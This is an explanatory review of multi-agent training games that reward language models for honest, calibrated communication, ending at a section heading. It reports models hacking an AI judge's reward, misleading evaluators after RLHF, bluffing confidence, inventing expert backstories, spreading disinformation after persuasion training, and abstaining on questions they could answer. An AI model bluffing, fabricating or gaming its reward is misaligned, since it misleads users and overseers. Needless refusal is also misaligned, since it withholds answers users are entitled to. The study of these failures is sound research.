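# Multi-agent games as a training signal for honest communication

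## What a training game is and what counts as honest communication

Language models often give false answers in the same assured tone as true ones. One way to correct this is to have models play games with other models during training. A training game is an interaction between two or more models whose outcome is used to train at least one of them, either as a reward or as a set of preferred and rejected responses. One model may answer questions while another decides whether to accept its answers. Two may argue in front of a third, or a group may have to agree on one answer. Designers choose payoffs under which honest communication should score best. Most of the research tests whether it does, and whether the models continue to communicate honestly outside the game.

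In *LACIE*, a study that trains a speaker against a simulated listener, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) asked the small open model Mistral-7B which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from Coolio's song "Gangsta's Paradise". Mistral answered *I'm Your Woman* with no sign of doubt, but the right answer is *Dangerous Minds*. If the listener, meaning the person or model that decides whether to accept the answer, knows nothing about either film, it can judge the answer only by its phrasing. Because the phrasing sounds knowledgeable, the listener accepts the wrong answer.

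In ordinary use, the exchange ends there. A game also scores the outcome. The speaker, which is the model giving the answer, tries the same question several times, the listener accepts or rejects each attempt, and a program checks each attempt against the answer key. The worst result is a wrong answer that the listener accepts. A wrong answer that sounds doubtful enough for the listener to reject is as good a result as a right answer that the listener accepts. A doubtful wrong attempt and a confident wrong one, with the doubtful one marked as preferred, form a training example. After training on such pairs, Mistral answered the Pfeiffer question by guessing "a Batman movie" and saying that it wasn't too sure. It still couldn't answer the question, but a listener would now have reason to look up the answer.

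### Three behaviours, none of them the same as accuracy

Accuracy, or how often a model's answers match the truth, mostly measures knowledge. Training games are instead meant to teach a model to make truthful statements, express calibrated confidence, and change its answer only for good reason.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it reports what the model rates as most probable. A model that learned a false fact and repeats it is therefore honest but not truthful. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured how often models' statements contradict their own beliefs. They gave each model a prompt with a motive to misstate a fact, then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms, and took a consistent answer to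 the neutral questions as the model's belief. None of the leading models they tested was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, though the highly capable ones tended to hold accurate beliefs over 70% of the time. Across 27 models, more training compute went with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and lower honesty (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are out of date, but the correlations in opposite directions show why an accuracy score can't replace an honesty score.

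A model can also make only true statements and still have low accuracy, because it can abstain. If it answers 40 out of 100 questions, all correctly, and replies "I don't know" to the rest, its accuracy is 40% even though it has made no false statements.

Calibration is the match between the confidence a model expresses and how often it is right. A model that gets 90 out of 100 questions right but claims certainty on all of them is overconfident, while a less accurate model that gets 60 right and states 60% confidence each time is well calibrated. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) calls this proportion between claim and justification *epistemic honesty*, and by that definition a model can be right most of the time and still be dishonest. Models can also express confidence without giving a number. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found models supporting their answers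 with invented backstories, such as having seen a film in a cinema, which listeners take as signs of expertise.

The remaining behaviour is persuasion-robustness, which means keeping a correct answer under pressure and giving up a wrong one when corrected. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, put 1,000 trivia questions to Llama-3.1-70B and replied to each answer, "I don't think so. Are you sure?" Accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, a drop that a test of first answers alone would have missed. A model that never changes its answer would pass this test but be useless in a conversation where the other party is right, so the researchers also test on a balanced set, in which half the challenges should be resisted and half accepted.

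### How the outcome of a game changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes how this applies to text. The situation is the prompt and the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the model is the *policy* that picks the action given the situation. Training samples whole responses, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, since otherwise it can drift into gibberish that scores well.

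The source of the reward matters more here than the algorithm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. In RLAIF, a language model does the rating instead. RLAIF with one policy, one judge and no opponent is the *judge-only baseline* for several of the games. A program can also compare the answer with a known correct one, which gives a *ground-truth reward* (RLVR in the papers).

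Preference optimisation works from pairs instead of scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the usual method, DPO, which needs no separate reward model. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives to a response, $\pi_0$ is the probability that the starting model gave it, $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the policy near its start, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. A pair records which response was better and leaves out by how much.

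Self-play means training one model by having copies of it fill the different roles. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the same model solves a maths problem under one prompt and argues against the solution under another. A weaker judge model then votes eight times. If six votes favour the solver, the solver earns a reward of 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. Training then updates the model on both sets of responses.

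Designers analyze such games by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. For example, a speaker and a listener might both earn a point whenever the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. If the speaker sounds sure only when it is probably right, and the listener accepts only answers that sound sure, neither gains by switching, so honesty is an equilibrium. But the same payoffs allow another equilibrium, in which the speaker always sounds sure and the listener accepts everything, provided that most answers are right. Tone then carries no information, so the listener has no reason to attend to it and the speaker has no reason to vary it.

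It also matters whether the other player learns. A frozen partner gives the policy a fixed target, but the partner's mistakes are fixed too, and the policy gets thousands of attempts at finding them. A co-trained partner learns alongside the policy and can close a loophole once the policy has found it. However, co-training is less stable (Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for their two-player training), and the players may collude by settling into behaviour that earns them both reward but defeats the purpose of the game. Many set-ups combine frozen and co-trained players. In the debate experiments, for example, the critic learns and the judge is frozen.

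Models that merely debate before answering are not being trained. In one test, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues let a strong and a weak model discuss a question for up to four turns, then scored the final answer. The discussion could change that answer, but it didn't update either model. The distinction is less clear when someone uses such a discussion to produce rewards. The debate in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) involves no training, but it is meant to give a weak judge better grounds for a verdict that could later be used to train a model.

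### Five measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. A lower ECE is better. If a model gives five answers at 90% confidence and five at 60%, and gets three right in each group, the gaps are 0.30 and 0, so the ECE is 0.15.

A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and gets 60% right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence does this. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose the right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and the wrong ones 0.7 and 0.2. The right answer has higher confidence in three of the four possible right–wrong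 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average.

Precision and recall describe what the listener does. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the listener accepts. In a study by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, people who saw 79 answers from the untrained Mistral accepted 31 right answers and 32 wrong ones, and rejected 6 right ones. Precision was 31/63, or 0.49, because they accepted most of the wrong answers, and recall was 31/37, or 0.84, because they rejected few of the right ones.

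For a judge, researchers want one number that covers both kinds of mistake. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) does this:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{R_+W_- - R_-W_+}{\sqrt{(R_+ + R_-)(W_+ + W_-)(R_+ + W_+)(R_- + W_-)}}$$

Here $R_+$ and $W_+$ count the right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $R_-$ and $W_-$ count the right and wrong answers that it rejects. If 90 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts 81 of the right answers and 9 of the 10 wrong ones is correct 82% of the time, but its MCC is 0 because it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. If it accepted only 2 of the wrong answers, its accuracy would rise only to 89%, while its MCC would rise to 0.56. Kenton and colleagues track MCC for this reason, and treat a fall in it during training as the sign of reward hacking, which is earning more reward by exploiting errors in how the game assigns it.

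### Why labels and approval are not enough

Much of this machinery would be unnecessary if every question had an answer key. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that where correct labels exist, one would simply use them. But nobody has an answer key for the summary of a very long document, for open-ended research, or for a question that depends on competing values.

Models also learn less from labels than one might expect. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7–8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or abstain. Answers the grader accepted earned 1, answers it rejected earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. On new questions, models trained with the answer key were no better at choosing which to answer than the untrained model was when it sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained where those answers disagreed most. The training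 taught the models to act on uncertainty they already had, and the grader's knowledge corrected about one answer in a hundred.

Friedl and colleagues proved that no training strategy based only on behaviour can guarantee an honest policy, even with perfect feedback during training. Suppose engineers train a model to judge whether code is correct, and every training label is right. The model may learn to report what it believes about the code, or it may learn to predict what the engineers would conclude. Both policies earn full reward until the code contains a flaw too subtle for the engineers to notice. A game that rewards behaviour has the same limit, so it can't guarantee honesty. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the dishonest policy is, so that question needs experiments.

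Without labels, training usually relies on human approval, which has its own biases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier findings that some flattering behaviours grow stronger after RLHF, possibly because raters favour responses that affirm their views. The best-known experiment on the wider problem, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), distinguished three rewards: actual correctness, the approval of a person with limited time, and the automatic imitation of that approval used in training. After RLHF on reading-comprehension questions and programming tasks, human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one reading setting, from 47% to 70% in the other, and from 30% to 48% in programming. The trained models fabricated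 more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' quick tests.

That result needs a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the experiment's code and found that it cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was never given the passages. When they supplied the full text and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They repaired only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. The missing text also isn't the whole explanation, because the hacking did not return when they removed the text again. In a reply printed with the LessWrong version of the re-examination, the original team said that truncation is common in practice and that they withheld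 the passage to imitate raters with no time to read it. On that reading, the experiment is about approval from someone who can't check the answers, just like the trivia listener. It is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models.

Better evidence has since come from AI judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school maths problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train by DPO on the verdicts. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou replaced the judge with an exact-match check and changed nothing else, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose slightly, so the reward was the cause. The answer format left room for a large gap between pass rate and accuracy, because it suppressed reasoning and kept the model wrong most of the time,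 and the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. With normal step-by-step reasoning, it shrank to around 10 points. Still, this was self-play, with one model in both roles, and the game itself produced the inflation.

A stricter judge causes a different failure. With a lenient judge, Yue and Vance's models learned to answer every question, and Llama-3.1-8B gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. With a strict judge, Llama learned to reply "I don't know" when asked for the capital of the Roman Empire. It gave that reply for 98% of the capitals of former states that it had named correctly before training, because the judge had rejected eleven correct answers of that kind among 750 training questions. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name. The problem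 did not show up in the overall accuracy and abstention rates.

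## Choosing what each player is rewarded for

The first step in designing a training game is to write down each player's reward for every outcome, then check whether any player could earn more by misleading the others. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) expresses this check as an inequality. In its game, a monitor model looks for deception in an agent's work, and a verifier decides whether the monitor's criticism is correct. Deception lowers the agent's expected reward when the expected penalty from verified criticisms exceeds the gain from deceiving. If a lie gains 1 point and the monitor proves one lie in four, the penalty for each proven lie must exceed 4 points. The monitor gains a fixed amount for exposing a real deception and loses the same amount for a false accusation or a missed deception.

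Few games have a verifier that reliable. Most use something closer to one of these four payoffs:

| Payoff | What it needs | What it tempts players to do |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker earns a point for each accepted answer | A listener, but no labels | Sound sure of everything |
| The speaker earns a point when the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one | A listener and an answer key | Give bad answers in a doubtful tone |
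| Every member of a group earns the same reward for the group's answer | Several models, and an answer key for the final answer | Leave the work to others, or guess when searching would take effort |
| Two debaters compete, and one gains what the other loses | Two debaters and a judge; labels are optional | Make claims that the judge can't check |

Some games instead reward a model for predicting its peers' answers, which needs no labels. Approval from another agent that doesn't check the work is an example of the first kind of reward.

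### A speaker that knows when it is wrong

The choice of reward can determine whether honesty or constant confidence scores higher. In an invented example, a speaker answers 60% of questions correctly and knows which answers are right. Its listener accepts every answer that sounds confident and rejects every answer that sounds doubtful. If the speaker gets 1 point each time the listener accepts, constant confidence averages 1.0 points per question, while honest hedging (sounding confident when right and doubtful when wrong) averages 0.6. If the speaker instead gets 1 point each time the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, constant confidence averages 0.6 and honest hedging averages 1.0.

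Suppose the listener also learns, and that it gains 1 for accepting a right answer, loses 3 for accepting a wrong one, and gets nothing for rejecting. It should then accept confident answers only if more than 75% of them are right. A speaker that always sounds confident is right 60% of the time, so the listener learns to reject everything, and the speaker's reward for acceptance falls from 1.0 to 0 per question. The speaker could regain trust by hedging honestly for a while, which would earn it 0.6 per question. But once the listener trusted it again, each bluff would earn an extra point, so the speaker would go back to bluffing.

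With the matching payoff, the speaker gets 0.4 per question if the listener rejects everything, whatever tone the speaker uses. But once the listener trusts the speaker again, honest hedging earns 1.0 per question and any bluff lowers that, so the speaker has no reason to bluff.

The risk of losing future business doesn't always keep a speaker honest when it is rewarded for acceptance. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses a two-period game in which an AI agent earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, even if it then fails. The agent knows its chance of success and reports high or low confidence, and the user knows neither how able nor how honest the agent is. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either period. If the user believed that the agent was reporting honestly, a failure after a confident report would look like bad luck, so a bluff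 would not damage the agent's reputation. Sometimes the agent does better by understating its confidence, because a user who doesn't delegate never sees it fail.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, so ignorance couldn't explain bad reports. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculate that this way of reporting lost 68% of the possible gains from delegation. Most of that loss came from information missing from the reports, so even a user who understood the agent's strategy couldn't recover it.

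The matching payoff has weaknesses too. A rejected wrong answer earns the full reward, so a speaker that is 70% sure of an answer earns 0.7 on average by giving it confidently, and close to 1 by giving nonsense in a doubtful tone. Reducing the reward for a rejected wrong answer to 0.5 removes much of this incentive. In the example above, honest hedging would then earn 0.8 per question, constant confidence 0.6 and constant nonsense 0.5. Giving the same 0.5 for "I don't know", as Yue and Vance did, lets an unsure model earn it honestly.

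A listener that only accepts or rejects also teaches the speaker a crude kind of calibration. The speaker does best by sounding sure of any answer that is more likely right than wrong, and is not rewarded for distinguishing 60% confidence from 95%. A proper scoring rule does reward this, because a forecaster earns the most on average by stating the probability it actually believes. But Arghal and colleagues point out that earlier work found some of these guarantees fail when the forecaster has a stake in the decision that follows, as a speaker rewarded for acceptance does.

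### Why talk can carry no information

Economists call communication *cheap talk* when messages affect payoffs only through what the listener does. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. A model's confident tone is cheap talk, while a quotation that the judge can look up is closer to disclosure.

Every cheap-talk game has a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information. For example, a speaker may always sound sure while its listener ignores tone, and neither gains by being the only one to change. Whether a better equilibrium also exists depends on the payoffs. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course, Wolitzky (2024) gives two cases in which every equilibrium is uninformative. In one, the speaker gains exactly what the listener loses. In the other, which is the acceptance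 payoff, the speaker wants the listener to say yes whatever the truth is. When the speaker and listener have common interests, there is an equilibrium in which the speaker reveals everything, in addition to the babbling one.

A speaker that only wants a sale is an exception. Suppose it has two products to sell, knows how good each one is, and earns the same for either. It can then say truthfully which is better, because it would gain nothing by lying. In the example Wolitzky works through, the honest comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, so both sides gain. By the same reasoning, a speaker that earns a point for any accepted answer has little reason to lie about which of two candidate answers is likelier, though it still has a strong reason to overstate how good the better one is.

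Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when interests overlap only partly. In the standard version of their model, the speaker knows a number $\theta$, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Here $\theta$ can stand for the chance that the speaker's answer is right. The listener forms an estimate $y$ and loses $(y-\theta)^2$, so it wants to be accurate. The speaker loses $(y-\theta-b)^2$, so it would like the estimate to be too high by $b$. Exact reports can't last, because a speaker whose listener believed them would add $b$ to every report. In equilibrium the speaker reveals only which of several intervals contains $\theta$, and the number of intervals $N$ has to satisfy

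$$2bN(N-1) < 1.$$

A bias of 0.05 allows up to three intervals, a bias of 0.1 allows two, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, which is babbling. With a bias of 0.1, the two intervals meet at 0.3, and the listener estimates 0.15 after a "low" report and 0.65 after a "high" one. A speaker at exactly 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either report. It prefers "low" below 0.3 and "high" above it.

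Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, concludes from this that models with partly conflicting rewards won't learn fine-grained communication, however large the channel between them. Shared rewards make it possible but don't guarantee it. In his smallest example, one player sees whether the world is in state A or B, and both earn 1 if the other player's action matches. Guessing earns 0.5 on average and a two-word code earns 1. The code works equally well with its words swapped, so separate training runs can produce incompatible codes. Babbling is also still an equilibrium. Language models start with words that already have established meanings, which may help, since theorists have shown that a small chance that the sender is simply honest and the receiver simply believes the message can, under some further conditions, single out the most informative equilibrium.

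But training doesn't always end at an equilibrium. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, replaced Crawford and Sobel's speaker with a simple reinforcement learner. When interests matched, babbling didn't last. Once a message became slightly associated with a state, sending it in that state earned a higher reward, so the learner did so more often. In simulations with 21 states, the learner captured at least 98% of the possible gain even when it started from babbling. It never communicated perfectly, because its random experiments made the listener cautious about every message. When interests conflicted, no outcome was stable. For some degrees of conflict, the learner kept inflating its reports and the listener kept adjusting, yet the messages stayed informative enough to leave both better off than in the best equilibrium.

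This result counts against Garrido-Merchán's claim that a protocol has to be an equilibrium to survive training. But it is about a learner that stores its values in a table and faces a listener that always knows the speaker's current strategy and responds to it perfectly. A frozen listener does neither, so it would go on believing the inflated reports.

The same work suggests that a speaker trained on acceptance would tend to bluff past the point at which a learning listener stops believing it. In the invented example, a speaker could sound sure of its 60 right answers and 19 of its 40 wrong ones. About 76% of its confident answers would be right, so the listener would accept all 79. But the speaker would have to commit to stopping there, because a twentieth bluff looks just as rewarding as the others. Calvano and colleagues note that their learner can't make such a commitment. It tries one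 message at a time, and the listener can't tell that any particular message was an experiment.

### When competition brings out the truth

Adding a second speaker can help if its interests differ from the first's. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, found that a decision maker never gains by consulting two fully informed experts in turn when both are biased in the same direction. When they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and letting them rebut each other can reveal the whole truth. Two copies of a speaker are therefore a poor check on each other if both earn points for acceptance.

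Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, have a stronger result for rivals that choose what evidence to produce. Think of two lobbyists who commission studies to sway a politician. Either one can always reveal everything, so neither will settle for less than full revelation would give it. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, neither can get more than that either. If some remaining doubt in the politician's mind favours one side, the other does better by producing evidence that removes it. In most such games, every equilibrium reveals the truth. (The zero-sum contest here is between the two senders. A zero-sum game between a speaker and its listener has the opposite result, with nothing communicated.)

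The result fails when the rivals can produce only a very limited range of evidence. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example in which competition leads two drug companies to withhold information. Each company's drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if it has more than a 50% chance of working well. If neither company reveals how well its drug works, each sells to 25% of customers. If both reveal this, each sells to 34%. But a company that reveals it alone sells to 20% while its rival sells to 40%, so neither reveals it. If each could also reveal how well the other's drug works, full revelation would be an equilibrium.

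The judge also matters. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) studied rivals who provide verifiable information and found that competition isn't generally enough when the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. A weak judge model may well be both. Language-model debaters can also make false claims, whereas Ravindran and Cui's lobbyists can choose which studies to run but can't misport the results. The theory is therefore encouraging for debate only to the extent that the judge can check the evidence and each debater can expose the other's errors.

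### Models trained to win an audience

The best-known experiment on training for acceptance leaves out both of these safeguards. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The model wrote two versions of each message. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, picked the version they preferred, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's stated reasons. The audience saw only the messages, so it could not check for invented details, and neither version could include criticism of the other. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new items per task against their sources.

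Training made the models more persuasive and, in most cases, less accurate. With the second method, Llama's sales pitches beat those of its untrained version 55.9% of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. Llama's campaign statements won 54.9% of comparisons, while the share containing disinformation rose from 5.08% to 6.41%. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, which won 57.5% of comparisons and contained disinformation in 4.79% of cases, up from 1.66%. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. People also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

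The paper reports these increases mostly in relative terms, as 14.0% more deceptive marketing and 188.6% more disinformation on social media. The absolute increases are about three pitches in a thousand and three posts in a hundred. Some of the headline results also pair figures from different runs. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from one training method and the 14.0% rise in deception from the other, and the election result pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

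Not every result got worse. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and other demographic facts instead of biographies, populist rhetoric and misrepresentation in sales still rose. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. They also point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, which might reduce the effect.

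These measures don't establish that the models knew their claims were false. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests for that. The researchers first use a neutral question to confirm that a customer-service model knows what a customer is owed, and only then give it a business reason to deny the claim. When they used this set-up for training, none of the rewards that favoured the business raised the rate of lying beyond noise, while training for honesty lowered it significantly. So there is fairly good evidence that rewarding acceptance makes small models less truthful, at least when the audience can't check what they say, but much weaker evidence that it teaches them to lie knowingly.

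## Training a speaker against a simulated listener

Like El and Zou's simulated audience, the listener in LACIE can't check what it reads. But LACIE also uses an answer key, so the speaker gains nothing when the listener accepts a false answer.

### From a trivia question to training pairs

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues started with 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with known answers. The base version of Mistral-7B, which has had no chat training, gave ten responses to each question, each one or two sentences long. The prompt asked it to show how confident it was and why. A second prompt extracted the short answer from each response, and a program marked that answer right if it exactly matched one of the accepted phrasings.

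The listener was another copy of Mistral-7B. Its prompt told it to pretend it knew nothing about the world and to judge only how the answer sounded. The listener still accepted most of the answers the same model had written, so the researchers blanked out the answer wherever it appeared in the response. The listener could read that the speaker was 100% sure who wrote *Paradise Lost*, but not whom the speaker had named. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) supports this precaution. It found that many language models translate expressions of uncertainty into numbers much as people do, but tend to confuse their own uncertainty about a statement with the speaker's.

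The listener gave each response a probability of acceptance, and the researchers counted the response as accepted if this was above 0.66, the median in the training data. About half of the responses therefore count as accepted whatever their quality, and "confident" means more confident than Mistral usually sounds.

One TriviaQA question asks which US number one single came from Diana Ross's album *Diana*. The answer is "Upside Down". Here are four invented responses, with invented probabilities:

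| Response | Listener's probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "It was 'Upside Down', easily the biggest hit on the album." | 0.84 | Right, accepted |
| "It might be 'Upside Down', but I'm guessing." | 0.31 | Right, rejected |
| "'Endless Love'. We danced to it at my sister's wedding." | 0.79 | Wrong, accepted |
| "Perhaps 'Touch Me in the Morning'? I hardly know her albums." | 0.18 | Wrong, rejected |

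LACIE ranks a right, accepted answer and a wrong, rejected answer equal first. A right, rejected answer comes next, and a wrong, accepted answer comes last. Any two responses of different rank make a training pair, so these four responses make five pairs:

- confident and right over doubtful and right
- confident and right over confident and wrong
- doubtful and wrong over doubtful and right
- doubtful and wrong over confident and wrong
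- doubtful and right over confident and wrong

The researchers kept 2,757 pairs of each of the five kinds, or 13,785 in total, and trained the speaker on them with DPO for up to 250 steps. A confident wrong answer, like the one about the wedding, is the rejected answer in three of the five kinds, so training discourages it most strongly.

Because the hesitant wrong answer ties for first place with the confident right one, no training pair ranks the confident right answer above it. The hesitant "Touch Me in the Morning" also ranks above the hesitant "Upside Down", even though "Upside Down" is correct, and a fifth of the training data ranks a wrong answer above a right one in this way.

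### What the trained speakers did

Training on right and wrong answers alone might also improve calibration, so the researchers trained a second set of models to prefer right answers to wrong ones, with no listener. They tested everything on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions, using the listener's probability of acceptance as the measure of confidence. These are the results for the base models, all of which are now well out of date:

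| Speaker | AUROC untrained | AUROC, correctness only | AUROC, LACIE | Recall, untrained → LACIE | Abstention, untrained → LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.76 → 0.55 | 0.8% → 25.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.40 → 0.37 | 13.2% → 35.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.30 → 0.40 | 12.9% → 32.8% |

Before training, the listener could learn almost nothing from a speaker's tone about whether the answer was right. LACIE raised AUROC by 20.7 points on average, and by 13.3 points compared with training on correctness alone. Precision rose by 18 points. All the training responses came from Mistral, so Llama3-70B couldn't learn from them which questions it could answer itself. Yet Llama3-70B's AUROC rose the most, which suggests that it learned something general about matching its tone to its own certainty.

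The advantage was less consistent for models that already had chat training. LACIE raised their AUROC by 12.7 points on average, but the chat version of Llama3-8B reached 0.72 with LACIE and 0.71 with correctness alone.

The effect carried over to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A judge model rated 27% of untrained Mistral's answers truthful, compared with 39% after training on correctness and 55% after LACIE. Informativeness fell from 0.99 to 0.90, partly because "I don't know" generally scores zero on that measure.

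The researchers also tested Mistral on people. Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk played a trivia game in which they had to accept or reject each of the model's answers, which were presented as a teammate's. The researchers chose 100 questions, half of which untrained Mistral had answered correctly, and dropped any answer where the worker already knew the solution. That left 79 answers from the untrained model and 78 from the trained one. The workers accepted 32 of the untrained model's wrong answers (about three quarters) and 17 of the trained model's (about two fifths). The number of right answers they accepted hardly changed, from 31 to 30.

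This is encouraging, because people don't share all of the simulated listener's quirks. But the study had only five workers and didn't include the model trained on correctness alone, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the listener. Only the automated tests include that model, and they use the same Mistral listener that produced the training data. If the speakers learned tricks specific to that listener, the tricks would look like better calibration in those tests.

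There is some other evidence that correctness alone isn't enough. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actual correctness, its accuracy rose but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the explanations weren't convincing, so evaluators often chose "unsure". (These experiments share the problems with the missing text that Chandna and colleagues found.)

### What it cost

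The trained speakers abstained far more often, although no training response was an abstention. They chose fairly sensibly when to abstain. Untrained Mistral had correctly answered 33% of the questions that trained Mistral declined, and 62% of the others. The difference was smaller for Llama3-70B, at 47% and 64%, so nearly half of its abstentions withheld an answer that the untrained model had got right. Mistral also withheld a correct answer to the Diana Ross question. It named "Upside Down" before training, but afterwards replied that it wasn't familiar with her work.

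The speakers don't seem to have learned to give hesitant nonsense, even though LACIE treats doubtful wrong answers as equal to right ones. Trained Mistral was right on 60% of the questions it chose to answer, about the same as before training. But Llama3-70B was right on 69% of the questions it answered after LACIE and 78% after training on correctness alone, even though it answered many more questions after the correctness training. Developers who care about accuracy as well as tone therefore lose some accuracy by treating right answers and doubtful wrong ones as equal.

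The program checks only the extracted answer. If a speaker names the right song and adds a false story about how it knows, the response earns full credit as long as the listener accepts it. After training, Mistral added more details to its answers, particularly when it was right, and nothing in the game discouraged it from inventing them. It could also be rude, as when it added "Duh." after answering "December", with 100% confidence, to a question about when the attack on Pearl Harbor happened.

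### Asking the listener for a forecast

LACIE's accept-or-reject listener can teach only coarse calibration. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by having the listener assign probabilities. The speaker, Llama 2 7B, writes a paragraph about a topic without seeing the question that will follow. The listener uses the paragraph to forecast the answer, and the speaker's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the listener gave to the correct answer.

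Suppose there are two possible answers and the speaker is right 60% of the time. If its paragraph leads the reader to put 60% on its favoured answer, the average reward is

$$0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx -0.67.$$

If the reader forecasts 95% after reading the paragraph, the average score falls to −1.23, because each confident error lowers it so much. A forecast of 60% gives the highest average.

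Reinforcement learning needs a speaker that already expresses some doubt, so Band and colleagues first sampled many paragraphs on each topic. Another model merged them into one and stated its confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the samples named one band and 5% another, the merged paragraph would express high confidence in the first and mention the second as a possibility. Llama learned to write such paragraphs directly, then was refined through reinforcement learning. The reader at this stage was an inexpensive trained substitute, and a penalty kept the speaker close to its starting point to limit how far it could exploit the substitute's mistakes.

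The resulting model was at least as accurate as a model trained with reinforcement learning for factual accuracy, and had a much lower calibration error. This held with human forecasters, and with simulated readers on science questions. The model also did well on short biographies, which it wasn't trained on, though some of its accuracy there came from making vaguer claims, and a speaker can always improve its calibration by saying less.

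### Listeners that read the reasoning

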